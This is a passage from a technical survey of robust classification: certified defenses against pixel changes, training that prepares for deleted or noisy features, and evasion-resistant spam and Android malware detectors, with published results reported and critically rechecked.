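where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s pixels out of d. If the probability of the winning class exceeds 0.5 + Δ, that class still has a majority after the attack. The proof makes no assumption about how the network works. In practice one has to estimate the probability from a finite sample, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%.

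For the MNIST digits, with d = 784 and s = 45, eight changed pixels give Δ = 0.38. The rule then certifies an image only if the network gives the same label on at least 88% of the random selections. With 12 changed pixels, Δ exceeds 0.5 and the rule can't certify any image. Keeping fewer pixels lowers Δ but leaves the network less information for classifying the image.

With s = 45, Levine and Feizi's classifier labelled about 97% of the MNIST test images correctly, and more than half of the images were certified against changes to at least eight pixels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the median certificate covered 16 pixels. A concurrent method that replaced pixels with random values achieved medians of 4 on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet. Under actual attacks on MNIST, the median image withstood changes to as many as 31 pixels, so the certificate may be conservative, although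 stronger attacks might succeed by changing fewer pixels.

Certificates for larger attacks are much rarer. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports how many test images the same method certifies against any change to up to 25 pixels:

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 32.4% | 7.6% |
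| MNIST | 15 | 86.3% | 4.3% |
| MNIST | 25 | 93.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.3% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 74.7% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the formula because Δ exceeds 0.5 in both rows. No network could do better under this rule. If the changed pixels must form a compact patch, a method can hide whole regions instead of scattered pixels. This restriction need not hold for missing words or failed sensors, which can be far apart.

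*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) compares randomised ablation with another certified classifier, Box-NN, on MNIST and the clothing images of FashionMNIST. It notes that the median certificate, the usual summary of such results, describes only one point on the curve of certified accuracy against attack size. Two classifiers with the same median of eight pixels can differ greatly in how many images they certify against one altered pixel, or against 20.

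## Experiments with deleted features

Globerson and Roweis measured how much accuracy robust training preserves in practice, which certificates and error bounds don't show. They trained FDROP and a linear SVM on complete data, then deleted features from the test data. They used small training sets, on which most learning algorithms are likely to overfit.

### One dominant feature

The first task uses artificial data with 20 features per example. The labels follow a logistic model with a weight of 5 on the first feature and −2 on each of the others. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the first accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the score, 25/(25 + 19 × 4). Any sensible learner will rely on it heavily, but a classifier without it would still have most of the evidence.

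Globerson and Roweis set the first feature to zero in a share of the test examples, which they varied from none to all. The SVM's error rose as the share grew, while the error of FDROP with K = 1 stayed roughly constant. The effect is modest, since every error rate in their plot lies between about 20% and 30%. During training, the adversary had deleted the first feature in every positive example where that feature equalled 1.

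This design suits FDROP almost perfectly because the deleted feature is the one its adversary would choose, and K equals the number of deleted features. The result confirms that the method works as intended, but real data rarely fit its assumptions so well.

### Digits with missing pixels

The next experiments use MNIST, with 50 training images per digit. Globerson and Roweis trained a separate classifier to distinguish the digits in each of 12 pairs, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 5. They chose only pairs on which an SVM had an error rate above 5%, so the averages leave out easy pairs such as 0 and 1, where robust training has less room to improve accuracy. They deleted between 0 and 150 of the 784 pixels from each of 300 test images and repeated the experiment with 20 random subsets of the data.

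FDROP's error grew more slowly than the SVM's as more pixels were deleted. However, the pixels were deleted at random, so the experiment doesn't measure performance against the most harmful deletions, which FDROP is trained to withstand. It shows that training against a few very harmful deletions also helps against many random ones.

The best values of K fit this reading. They rose with the number of deleted pixels, but their averages stayed between about 10 and 20, even for 150 deletions. A random deletion often hits a pixel that is already black or one that counts against the correct digit. Suppose that six of ten features each contribute 1 to the margin and the other four each contribute −0.5. The worst single deletion lowers the margin by 1, while a random deletion lowers it by only 0.4 on average. A small K can therefore match the effect of a much larger number of random deletions.

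Globerson and Roweis chose K separately for each pair of digits and each deletion level, using 200 held-out images with the same deletions as the test images. They did this to keep the comparison with the SVM fair, so the SVM's norm penalty was also the best one for that level of deletion. But a user rarely has such images in advance, and the experiment does not establish how well FDROP performs when K is wrong.

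They also show how the adversary alters individual images. With K = 50, it makes a 5 look like a 3 and a 9 look like a 7 by deleting the parts of the strokes that distinguish them. Some deletions thus remove nearly all the evidence for the correct digit, which matters in the later MNIST experiments.

### Spam with missing words

For spam, they used two collections of emails:

- SpamBase, a public dataset of 4,601 emails with 57 terms, of which 39.4% are spam.
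- A private collection of 5,000 emails from the mailbox of one of the two researchers, with 185 terms and 40% spam.

In both cases they trained on 50 emails, tuned on 200 and tested on 300, with up to 50 terms deleted.

On SpamBase, FDROP did better than the SVM even when no terms were missing. Globerson and Roweis suggest that either the emails change over time or the SVM overfits. If they drew the training and test emails at random from the same collection, as they did with the digits, only overfitting can explain the result. FDROP would then be a better regulariser for very small training sets. The tuning set contains four times as many labelled emails as the training set. A real user would probably train on most of those too, and the SVM might then catch up.

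On the private emails, FDROP was better for up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, the errors of both methods approached 40%, the error of a filter that labels every email legitimate. This rise would be surprising if the deletions were spread evenly over all 185 terms, because 20 deletions would leave about nine tenths of an email's words. It would make more sense if the deletions were limited to terms that the email contained. Either way, no choice of weights helps once the informative words are gone.

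### Two copies of the label

Dekel and colleagues first tested a more extreme version of the dominant feature. They generated 1,000 examples with 20 features, labelled them with a linear rule and then flipped each label with probability 0.2. They then added two copies of the resulting label as features, so a classifier can predict the label perfectly from either copy. Without the copies, no classifier can achieve an error below about 0.20, because the flips are unpredictable.

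They trained on half of the examples and tested on the other half:

| Features removed from the test data | SVM error | Linear program's error |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the label | 0 | 0 |
| Both copies | 0.477 | 0.22 |

These are averages over 100 repetitions, with uncertainties of 0.004 and 0.002 for the two errors in the last row. The SVM does hardly better than guessing because it has put nearly all its weight on the copies. Once the copies give every training example a large enough margin, using the other features can't reduce the training loss any further. The linear program must also get a sufficient margin when both copies are deleted, so it learns useful weights for the other 20 features and comes close to the best possible error.

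Anyone who knew that the copies might disappear could leave them out of training. The error would then be about 0.22 whether or not the copies were deleted, whereas the linear program makes no mistakes as long as one copy survives. But Dekel and colleagues used settings that helped the linear program. They gave each copy a value of 10 and each ordinary feature a value of 1, and set the adversary's allowance to 20, just enough to delete both copies. They don't report how FDROP does on this task. With K = 2, its adversary could also delete both copies, so FDROP might have done equally well.

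### An adversary who pays for features

In the main experiments, the adversary chooses deletions to attack the classifier being tested, whereas the earlier tests deleted features at random. For each test example, it ranks the features by ywⱼxⱼ/vⱼ, the contribution of feature j divided by its value. It then goes down the list and deletes each feature that has a positive contribution and fits within the remaining allowance.

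This procedure finds the worst deletion if all values are equal, but it may not if they differ. Suppose that the allowance is 10, that deleting one feature uses 1 of it and lowers the margin by 2, and that deleting another uses all 10 and lowers the margin by 10. The adversary deletes the first feature because it does more harm per unit of allowance, and then has too little left to delete the second. The margin falls by 2 when it could have fallen by 10. The measured errors are therefore a lower limit on what the worst permitted deletion could cause.

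Dekel and colleagues set the values by mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each feature, they looked for the threshold c at which knowing whether the feature exceeds c most reduces uncertainty about the label. The value assigned to the feature is the mutual information at that threshold, scaled so that the values average 1. With two equally common classes, a yes/no feature that always matches the label carries 1 bit, and one that matches it 80% of the time (in both classes) carries 0.28 bits, so deleting the first counts 3.6 times as much toward the adversary's limit. A corner pixel that is always black carries no information, so deleting it doesn't count toward the limit, but it also does no harm.

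These values were nearly equal on SpamBase, but they matter a great deal on MNIST. Dekel and colleagues report that when the values were equal, an adversary with even a small allowance could severely harm the performance of every method they tried, including their own. The pictures of digits with deleted pixels suggest why. An 8 differs from a 3 mainly in the strokes that close its left side, so an adversary who can delete those strokes within a small allowance can turn the 8 into a 3. Training can't recover information that is no longer in the image. Giving informative pixels higher values prevents this by limiting how many the adversary can delete. If each such pixel has a value of 5, an allowance of 50 is enough to delete only ten of them.

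The results on digits thus hold for an adversary who finds the most useful pixels hardest to delete, and the allowance in these experiments is not a number of pixels. Every method failed against an attacker who could change any pixel equally easily.

### Medical, spam and digit data

Dekel and colleagues compared their linear program and their capped Perceptron with an SVM and a faster implementation of FDROP. They used ten random training-test splits of each dataset and tuned all methods on held-out training data. For the digits, they averaged over all 45 pairs. Besides deleting features, they tried replacing them with random noise with the original feature's mean and variance. The table shows the results for their two methods.

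| Data | Features | Deleted features | Features replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 569 tumours | 10 | Better than SVM, level with FDROP | No clear difference |
| SpamBase, 4,601 emails | 57 | Better than SVM, level with FDROP | Better than SVM, level with FDROP |
| USPS digits, 9,298 images | 256 | Better than both | Better than both |
| MNIST digits, 70,000 images | 784 | Better than both | Better than both |

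The linear program seemed more accurate against deletion and the Perceptron more accurate against noise.

On four datasets, all the robust methods did better than the SVM when an adversary deleted features, choosing them separately for each classifier. This result supports preparing for deletion more strongly than the tests with random pixels do. The reason for the advantage over FDROP on digits is less clear. Dekel and colleagues attribute it to redundancy, since many pixels carry similar information and their methods spread the weight over more of them. But in another synthetic experiment, they made the data highly redundant by computing 40 noisy features from only three underlying numbers, and the linear program did no better than FDROP against deletion, although it did better against noise.

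The values assigned to the features may also explain the results. The adversary in the test follows these values, which the linear program uses in training and FDROP does not. The two methods tie on SpamBase, where the values are nearly equal, and the linear program does better on MNIST, where equal values would ruin every classifier. The methods also differ in their loss and in their limit on the weights, and the experiments do not test these differences separately.

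An ordinary hinge loss with a cap on each weight and no adversary would have been an especially informative baseline. The cap limits the ℓ∞ norm of the weights, which corresponds to changes of limited ℓ1 size, such as deletions. If this baseline had performed as well as the linear program, the cap would explain the result, and training against an adversary, which takes more computation, would be unnecessary. The SVM in these comparisons has an ℓ2 penalty, so its worse results don't show whether a better-chosen norm would be enough.

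### Random deletion as a weighted ridge penalty

If features fail at random, training on random deletions seems natural. One way is to add many copies of each training example, each with different features missing. *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2013) instead calculates the average loss over all possible deletions. For squared loss, the calculation is short and gives an exact penalty.

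If we delete each feature independently with probability q and divide the surviving ones by 1 − q, we multiply feature j by a random number mⱼ, which is 0 with probability q and 1/(1 − q) otherwise. The division makes up for the deleted features by keeping the mean of mⱼ at 1. The mean of mⱼ² is (1 − q)/(1 − q)² = 1/(1 − q), so the variance of mⱼ is 1/(1 − q) − 1 = q/(1 − q).

The prediction on the altered input is Σⱼ wⱼxⱼmⱼ. Its mean is the original prediction, w·x. Because the deletions are independent, the variances of the terms add up to q/(1 − q) · Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ². The average squared error of a random prediction equals the squared error of its mean plus its variance, so

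average loss = (y − w·x)² + q/(1 − q) · Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ².

For w = (3, 4), x = (1, 1) and q = 0.5, the prediction is 0, 6, 8 or 14 with equal probability. The mean is 7 and the variance is 25, which matches 1 × (9 + 16). Adding an intercept that is never deleted doesn't change the argument.

Summed over the training set, the penalty is q/(1 − q) · Σⱼ wⱼ²Sⱼ, where Sⱼ is the sum of the squares of feature j over all examples. This is ridge regression with a separate penalty for each feature. The factor q/(1 − q) is 1 at q = 0.5 and 9 at q = 0.9. With 0/1 features, Sⱼ is the number of emails that contain word j, so a word that occurs in 400 emails gets 40 times the penalty of one that occurs in 10. Dividing each feature j by √Sⱼ beforehand makes this the ordinary ridge penalty.

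Leaving out the division by 1 − q makes little difference to the training. The weights are larger by a factor of 1/(1 − q), but their proportions are the same. The longer account of the work, *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, mistakenly gives the variance factor in its formula for the weights as q(1 − q). It should be q/(1 − q), as in the paper's own table of variances.

The single training point x = (2, 1, 1) with y = +1 shows how this penalty differs from a fixed one. Ordinary ridge regression makes the weights proportional to the features, so the first feature gets the largest weight. The new penalty depends only on the contributions wⱼxⱼ and penalizes them all in the same way. At q = 0.5, every contribution is 0.25, so the weights are (0.125, 0.25, 0.25), exactly half of FDROP's weights for this point with K = 1. The weights for (1, 2, 1) are also exactly half of FDROP's. No single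 norm penalty on the weights can produce FDROP's proportions on both points, but random deletion can because its penalty changes with the data.

With more training examples, the two methods no longer give the same result. The weighted penalty uses only the total Sⱼ for each feature, whereas FDROP's worst deletions depend on each example and its label.

For logistic loss, no exact formula of this kind exists. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* gives an approximation for small changes, which in the notation used here adds

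½ p(1 − p) · q/(1 − q) · Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ²

to the loss of each example, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the positive class. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99% sure, so the penalty nearly vanishes for confident predictions. For their experiments, the researchers chose an upper bound on the average loss, which gave better results in most of their tests than the approximation did. Computing its gradient takes about ten times as long as for ordinary logistic loss.

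### Random-deletion training on digits and documents

van der Maaten and colleagues tested this on all ten MNIST digits, with the full 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They deleted up to 90% of the test pixels at random. As in the earlier digit experiments, they tuned the settings for each deletion level on images with the same share of missing pixels. With half of the pixels missing, random-deletion training improved on the same loss with an ordinary norm penalty by these amounts:

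| Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Squared | 40% |
| Exponential | 47% |
| Logistic | 60% |

These figures are presumably relative reductions in error, so that 60% would mean an error of 40% falling to 16%.

Random-deletion training with logistic loss also beat FDROP at every deletion level, but with the other two losses it did so only when many pixels were missing. FDROP improved only modestly on the ordinary hinge loss. Without deletion in training, hinge loss did better than logistic loss on these data, so the choice of logistic loss doesn't explain why random-deletion training beat FDROP. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* concludes that preparing for the average case is better than preparing for the worst case.

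That conclusion holds for random failures, as one would expect, because the test deletions came from the same kind of random process as the training deletions, at a rate the researchers could tune to. The ranking might have been reversed if an adversary had chosen the pixels and attacked each classifier separately, as in the test by Dekel and colleagues. Random deletion during training may also help against such an adversary. In the task with two copies of the label, a deletion rate of 0.5 removes both copies in a quarter of all cases, which is enough to make a learner find useful weights for the other features.

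With squared loss, random-deletion training is ridge regression on rescaled features, apart from a common factor on the weights. A user could get the same classifier with standard software by dividing each pixel by √Sⱼ and adjusting the weights afterwards. The 40% improvement over an ordinary penalty therefore shows that using the same penalty for every pixel is a poor choice when some pixels are nearly always black, not that norm penalties fail against random deletion.

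Random deletion can also help when no features are missing from the test data. On Amazon product reviews with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, it reduced the error by up to 22%, and the best deletion rates were around 0.8 or 0.9. Cross-validation often set the additional ℓ2 penalty to zero, which suggests that random deletion had made it unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, with logistic loss and simple image features, the error fell from 32.5% to 29.4%, but with squared loss it fell only from 32.6% to 32.3%. A gain on incomplete test data may therefore come partly from better regularisation, as it seems to for FDROP on SpamBase.

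### Random deletion as the worst case of another game

Randomly deleting features during training, usually called dropout, also solves a worst-case problem, though one with a weaker adversary than FDROP's. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020) prove this for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*.

The adversary multiplies each feature by random noise between 0 and 1/(1 − q). It may choose the noise distribution for each feature, but the noise must have mean 1, be independent across features, and not depend on the example or its label. By the theorem, the most harmful choice for any weights is to delete each feature with probability q and divide the remaining features by 1 − q. Training on random deletions therefore minimises the worst-case loss over all noise of this kind.

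The proof rests on convexity. With the other features fixed, the loss is a convex function f of the noise m on one feature, so it lies on or below the straight line between its values at the two ends of the interval. The average height of that line depends only on the mean of m, which is fixed at 1. The average loss can therefore be at most

q · f(0) + (1 − q) · f(1/(1 − q)),

and random deletion reaches this value because it uses only the two ends. Repeating the argument for each feature in turn completes the proof. For squared loss, one can check the result directly. No noise on this interval with mean 1 has a variance above q/(1 − q), the factor in the weighted ridge penalty. Hinge loss is convex as well, so the same reasoning applies to it.

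The dispute between average-case and worst-case training is thus partly about what the adversary knows. FDROP's adversary sees each email and its label before deleting anything, while Blanchet and colleagues' adversary must choose one noise distribution for all emails. A spammer who removes "hurricane" only from spam breaks their third rule because the change depends on the label, whereas sensor failures at random moments satisfy the rule.

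Even then, the mean-1 rule is easy to overlook. When a sensor fails, its feature becomes zero, but the surviving readings don't grow to compensate. The guarantee covers such inputs only if the user divides the surviving features by the share expected to survive. With this correction, training at deletion rate q also covers every lower rate, because the resulting multipliers still lie between 0 and 1/(1 − q).

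Blanchet and colleagues also propose a way to set the deletion rate q. In large samples, the training loss of an ordinary fit underestimates the true expected loss about half the time. They therefore choose q proportional to 1/√n, with a constant that makes the training loss with deletion exceed the true expected loss with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Like the shrinking budget for robust regression, this rate protects against overfitting. To prepare for a faulty sensor, a user should instead set q from the sensor's failure rate.

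### Missing columns in tabular data

Recent experiments on missing features mostly concern other kinds of model. *TabFSBench* (2025) is a benchmark for tabular data, such as medical or financial records, in which features appear or disappear between training and use. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses it to test TabPFN v2, a neural network trained in advance on many tables so that it can predict on a new one without further training. As the benchmark removed more features at random, TabPFN v2 lost more of its performance than a standard neural network or CatBoost, a method based on decision trees. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites the benchmark's finding that TabPFN v2 has limited applicability when features shift, and lowers the model's rating for robustness to changed columns from 10 to 9.

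The evaluation of TabPFN v2 measures the gap between performance with all features and with some missing. A model with a larger gap can still be the better choice. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% is more accurate on the incomplete data than one that falls from 82% to 78%.

These comparisons also don't show which training method to use. TabPFN v2, the neural network and CatBoost differ in structure and in how much data they have seen, so differences in their results are weak evidence about the value of preparing for deletion. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* suggests only that the other two models may have some built-in resistance to shifts. To compare the methods discussed here, one would train the same model against worst-case deletion, on random deletion and with several tuned norm penalties, then test each version on random and targeted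 deletions at rates that can't be inferred from the tuning data.

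## Tests on spam and malware detectors

Spam and malware detectors are a harder test of choosing the penalty by the dual norm than the tests with deleted features. In those tests, researchers changed numbers in a table, whereas a spammer or malware author has to change an actual email or program and keep it working.

### Five penalties against an attacker who makes few edits

Demontis and colleagues tested whether the ℓ∞ penalty, which duality recommends against such an attacker, works best in practice. They used two collections:

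- About 75,000 emails from 2007, two thirds of them spam, with 200 features that record whether a term is present. The attacker can add or remove any of these terms.
- About 11,500 PDF files, just over half of them malicious, with 114 features that count keywords for actions such as opening an embedded document. The attacker can only increase the counts, because removing a keyword could break the file. No count may exceed its highest value in the training data.

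They trained SVMs with five penalties: ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, the elastic net and their own compromise between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. They averaged the results over five runs, each with 500 training examples and 500 test examples. The attacker knew the trained weights and lowered the score of every malicious test example as far as the budget allowed. For each budget, they measured how well the classifiers separated the two classes at false-positive rates of up to 10%.

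The ℓ∞ penalty gave the most secure classifier, whose performance fell most slowly as the number of edits grew. The researchers also altered an image of a 9 so that the classifiers would take it for an 8. The ℓ∞ penalty and the compromise resisted large changes to a few pixels better, while the ℓ2 penalty and the elastic net resisted slight changes to many pixels better. This is the reversal that duality predicts, though a single image is weak evidence for it.

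The classifiers in this test weren't tuned for accuracy alone. The tuning also rewarded zero weights and evenness, which Demontis and colleagues define as

‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞).

Evenness is 1 if all d weights have the same absolute value and 1/d if only one weight isn't zero. An SVM tuned only for accuracy could be easier to evade than the one tested.

### Sparse weights or spread weights

Spreading the weight over more words has drawbacks. Suppose two filters both give a spam email a score of 2. The first uses 10 words with weights of 1 or −1, and the second uses 100 words with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. It takes at least two edits to bring the first filter's score down to zero and at least 20 to bring down the second's. But the second filter has to store and look up ten times as many weights, and its decisions are harder to explain to a user.

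Under the compromise penalty, (1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, increasing a weight that is below the largest one adds 1 − ρ to the penalty per unit of weight, so a feature that lowers the loss by less than this per unit gets no weight. Increasing the largest weight adds a further ρ per unit, which encourages spreading weight more evenly across the remaining features. Demontis and colleagues call the penalty octagonal because, with two features, the weights for which it equals 1 form an octagon.

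In the tests, the octagonal penalty produced much sparser weights than the ℓ∞ penalty, with a loss of security that the paper describes as marginal. A designer who needs a small, fast filter therefore doesn't have to accept the weakness of a pure ℓ1 penalty. On the PDF files, the octagonal SVM was also more secure than the standard SVM even though its weights were less even, so evenness evidently isn't the right measure for every attack.

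### Limiting each weight in an Android detector

Drebin detects Android malware by examining an app's files without running the app. Its features include which permissions the app requests, which system functions it calls, and which web addresses it contains. Each feature is 0 or 1, and a linear SVM labels the app as malware if the score is zero or higher.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, derive a more secure version from the amount by which each edit can lower the score. If f is the score and the attacker changes K features to turn x into x′, then

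(f(x) − f(x′))/K ≤ (top-K norm of w)/K ≤ ‖w‖∞.

The middle expression is the average of the K largest absolute weights, so it can't exceed the largest one. For w = (3, 4) and K = 2, the average is 3.5 and the largest absolute weight is 4. Capping every weight therefore limits the average damage per edit, however many edits the attacker makes.

Their classifier, Sec-SVM, minimises the usual SVM objective but keeps each weight between a lower and an upper bound, and it is trained without an adversary. This makes it very close to a hinge loss with capped weights, the baseline missing from Dekel and colleagues' experiments. The Android study does not include FDROP or Dekel and colleagues' linear program, so it remains unclear how much training against an adversary helps beyond capping the weights.

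An attack does enter the choice of the bounds. In the Android study, Demontis and colleagues tried upper bounds of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and lower bounds of −0.1, −0.5 and −1. They chose the pair with the highest value of

detection rate without an attack + 0.01 × average detection rate under simulated attacks,

with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless apps cause a false alarm. The small factor keeps the bounds from sacrificing much ordinary accuracy.

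The data contained 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps. Each of ten runs used 30,000 apps for training and kept the 10,000 features whose frequencies differed most between the classes. The comparison included the standard SVM and a classifier that averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on random subsets of the apps and features. Averaging also spreads the weight, though less than the bounds do.

Without an attack, the averaged SVMs detected more than 96% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate, and the other two classifiers detected slightly less. Against an attacker who knew the weights, the standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two edits, while Sec-SVM's took 15 edits to fall that far. The researchers describe this as a roughly tenfold improvement, although 15 is 7.5 times two. Much of the difference comes from the size of the weights. The largest absolute weight was about 2.5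 in the SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so two edits could lower the SVM's score by at most about 5, and 15 edits could lower Sec-SVM's by at most about 7.5.

An attacker who makes enough edits can still evade detection. After many changes, the features of the altered malware closely resembled those of harmless apps, and no classifier can separate examples with the same features. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the choice of features and recommend ones that are harder to manipulate. But Sec-SVM's detection rate without an attack was significantly lower when they trained it only on features from the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components.

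### Edits that go only one way

Adding a feature to an app is usually easier than removing one, because an app can request a permission it never uses but can't give up one it needs. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for a realistic edit: the attacker must be able to carry it out, the program must keep its original behaviour, the result must look plausible to a person, and the change must survive the detector's preprocessing.

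Attackers typically evade a malware detector by adding features that look harmless, rather than deleting ones that look malicious. FDROP protects against this attack only indirectly. During training, its adversary deletes harmless-looking features from harmless apps, which discourages the classifier from relying heavily on any one of them.

The worst-case formula changes as well. Let malicious examples have the label +1, and suppose the attacker can increase features by any amounts whose norm is at most ε, but can't decrease any. Increasing a feature with a positive weight would only raise the score. Write w⁻ for the weights with every positive entry replaced by zero. Under an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit, the largest possible fall in the score is then

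ε‖w⁻‖_* instead of ε‖w‖_*.

The difference can reverse the ranking of two detectors. The table assumes an ℓ1 limit of ε = 2, which allows changes such as adding two keywords to a PDF file.

| Weights | Evenness | Bound for changes in both directions | True worst fall from additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −0.5) | 0.56 | 8 | 1 |
| (2, −2) | 1 | 4 | 4 |

An ℓ∞ penalty is smaller for the second detector, although additions can harm it four times as much as the first. This explains the puzzling result on the PDF files. Demontis and colleagues point out that their evenness measure allows for any kind of change, whereas the simulated attack on PDF files could only increase counts.

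The same proof gives a one-way version of Xu and colleagues' theorem. If the attacker changes only malicious examples, has a total budget of c and faces no upper limit on the features, the worst-case hinge loss is the ordinary loss plus c‖w⁻‖_*. This result requires a malicious training example with a margin of at most 1. Non-separable data might not contain one, because the misclassified example might be a harmless app, which the attacker has no reason to change. The penalty c‖w⁻‖_* isn't a norm, since w and −w can give different values.

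With 0/1 features, the attacker can add only features that the app lacks. Adding K features can lower the app's score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute values among the negative weights of the missing features. If an app already has most of the harmless-looking features, the attacker has few left to add.

The tuning in the Android study went partly in this direction by selecting bounds that allow larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of a harmless app. As a result, an attacker who could both add and remove features mostly removed them from malware when attacking Sec-SVM, but mostly added them against the standard SVM.

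### Scores that additions can't lower

If no weight is negative, w⁻ is zero and additions can't lower the score, whatever the budget. Detectors with this property are called monotone. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) derives them from the unequal difficulty of adding and removing features. It also proves that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotone one after a suitable change to the features. In principle, monotonicity therefore need not reduce accuracy, provided one finds the right features.

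With ordinary features, requiring a detector to be monotone usually makes it less accurate, because no feature can lower an app's maliciousness score. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, the harmless app must score at least as high. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that, in earlier work, enforcing monotonicity reduced a malware classifier's detection rate over time by 13%.

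*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) offers less drastic options. It lets the designer choose a direction for each feature. For example, the designer might require that an account's suspicion score never increase as its number of followers rises, so that an attacker has to buy followers to evade the classifier by changing this feature. The paper also separates features that are cheap to change from expensive ones, and requires that changing only the cheap ones can't make an example pass as benign if it was classified as malicious with high confidence.

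For a linear classifier with 0/1 features, this requirement is easy to check. If the easily changed features have weights of −0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, changing them can lower the score by at most 1, so malware with a score above 1 remains detected. Sec-SVM could implement this requirement by setting tighter bounds on the weights of these features. In the Android study, Demontis and colleagues used the same bounds for all features and argued that it may be very difficult to identify which ones are harder to manipulate.

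### Features that change together

Real edits rarely change one feature at a time. Recent tests of Android detectors simulate an attacker who copies self-contained pieces of code from harmless apps, and each piece can add several features. Counting features can then overstate how far the attacker can lower the detector's score. Suppose one piece adds two features with weights of −2 and 1.5, and another adds two features with weights of −0.4 each. The first piece lowers the score by 0.5 and the second by 0.8. A formula based on adding any single feature would give a drop of 2, which neither piece can cause.

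Counting features can also understate the damage from one edit. If a piece of code adds ten features with weights of −0.5 each, inserting it lowers the score by 5, even though no weight exceeds Sec-SVM's cap. The worst combination of pieces is also harder to find, because two pieces may add some of the same features, so sorting features by weight, as in FDROP, no longer works.

One remedy is to measure the attacker's budget in parts of the file. A PDF file has a tree structure, and *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* considers attackers who may delete or insert anything within a limited number of its branches. All linked changes within one branch then count as one change.

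### Current detectors and drift over time

Malware also changes in ways that are not aimed at any particular classifier. *DRMD* (2025), which introduces a detector trained by reinforcement learning, says that harmless apps gain new functions while malware adapts to resemble them, so the training data become steadily less representative. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark spanning 12 years of Android apps, confirms that this long-term change makes detectors less robust.

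*Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) traced most of the decline in the performance of Drebin's SVM to roughly 100 features. Malware authors had begun to add some features that suggested a program was harmless and to abandon others that suggested it was malicious. Relying on the second kind creates the same problem as in the spam filter that depends on "hurricane". The paper proposes bounding the weights of the unstable features and leaving the other weights free.

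*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) compares old and new detectors under drift. The study used 224,965 apps from Google Play, training the detectors on apps from 2021 and testing them on apps from the 30 months starting in July 2022. Every month, each detector also learned from 400 newly labelled apps. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The third column shows the share of caught malware that could evade the detector after an attacker who knew the model added up to 100 pieces of harmless code. In the last column, the attacker alters all malware, and the altered apps also enter the monthly retraining.

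| Detector | F1 without an attack | Evasion after additions | F1 with attacks during retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin's SVM | 30.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9% | 100% | 5.5% |
| Linear, no negative weights | 23.6% | 0% | 23.6% |
| Random forest | 38.3% | 100% | 7.5% |
| DRMD | 43.6% | 100% | 32.3% |
| MalSets without the monotone restriction | 48.1% | 96.5% | 36.7% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% |

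The classifiers in the second and third rows use the same training algorithm, but Sec-SVM's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the other's lie between 0 and 2. Switching from Sec-SVM's bounds to the nonnegative ones lowers F1 by 3.3 points and prevents all evasion by adding features. The zeros in the table follow mathematically from the nonnegative weights, so a stronger attack that only adds features couldn't change them. Herzog and colleagues leave out attackers who remove signs of malice, so the zeros don't cover those attacks.

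Some other detectors now outperform linear models, with or without an attack. Herzog and colleagues' detector, MalSets, turns each text string that describes a feature into a list of numbers using a small neural network, then keeps the largest value in each position across all the strings. Adding a string can raise these maxima but never lower them. The final score is a sum of the maxima with non-negative weights, so adding a string cannot lower the score either. In a linear model, by contrast, adding features typical of harmless software can offset signs of malice.

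MalSets can also use strings that didn't exist during training, which made up 85% of the distinct strings in the test period. Limiting it to the 10,000 features the other detectors use lowers its F1 to 35.0%. This is still far above the linear monotone model's 23.6%, so most of its advantage comes from the model's design. The monotone restriction still lowers MalSets' F1 by about a fifth.

All these scores look poor compared with the detection rates of the 2017 study. Detecting 95% of malware with a false positive rate of 1% would give an F1 of about 88% at that study's share of malware. The two studies label malware differently, but their handling of time probably also contributes to the gap. The earlier study split its apps at random, so a classifier could train on apps newer than those it was tested on. McFadden and colleagues warn that ignoring dates or using an unrealistic share of malware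 can substantially inflate results.

Their own tests suggest that bounded weights still slow down weaker attackers. With at most 20 submissions per app to the detector, random additions of code evaded the SVM in 74% of cases and Sec-SVM in 54%. Their strongest attack, which learns which pieces of code to add, succeeded in 99% of cases against the SVM and 98% against Sec-SVM. In the test by Herzog and colleagues, where the attacker could add up to 100 pieces, random additions succeeded about equally often against both classifiers. Capping the weights increases the number of edits an attacker needs, so it helps less when the attacker can make many. The two groups also chose their test malware differently, which may explain part of the difference in results.

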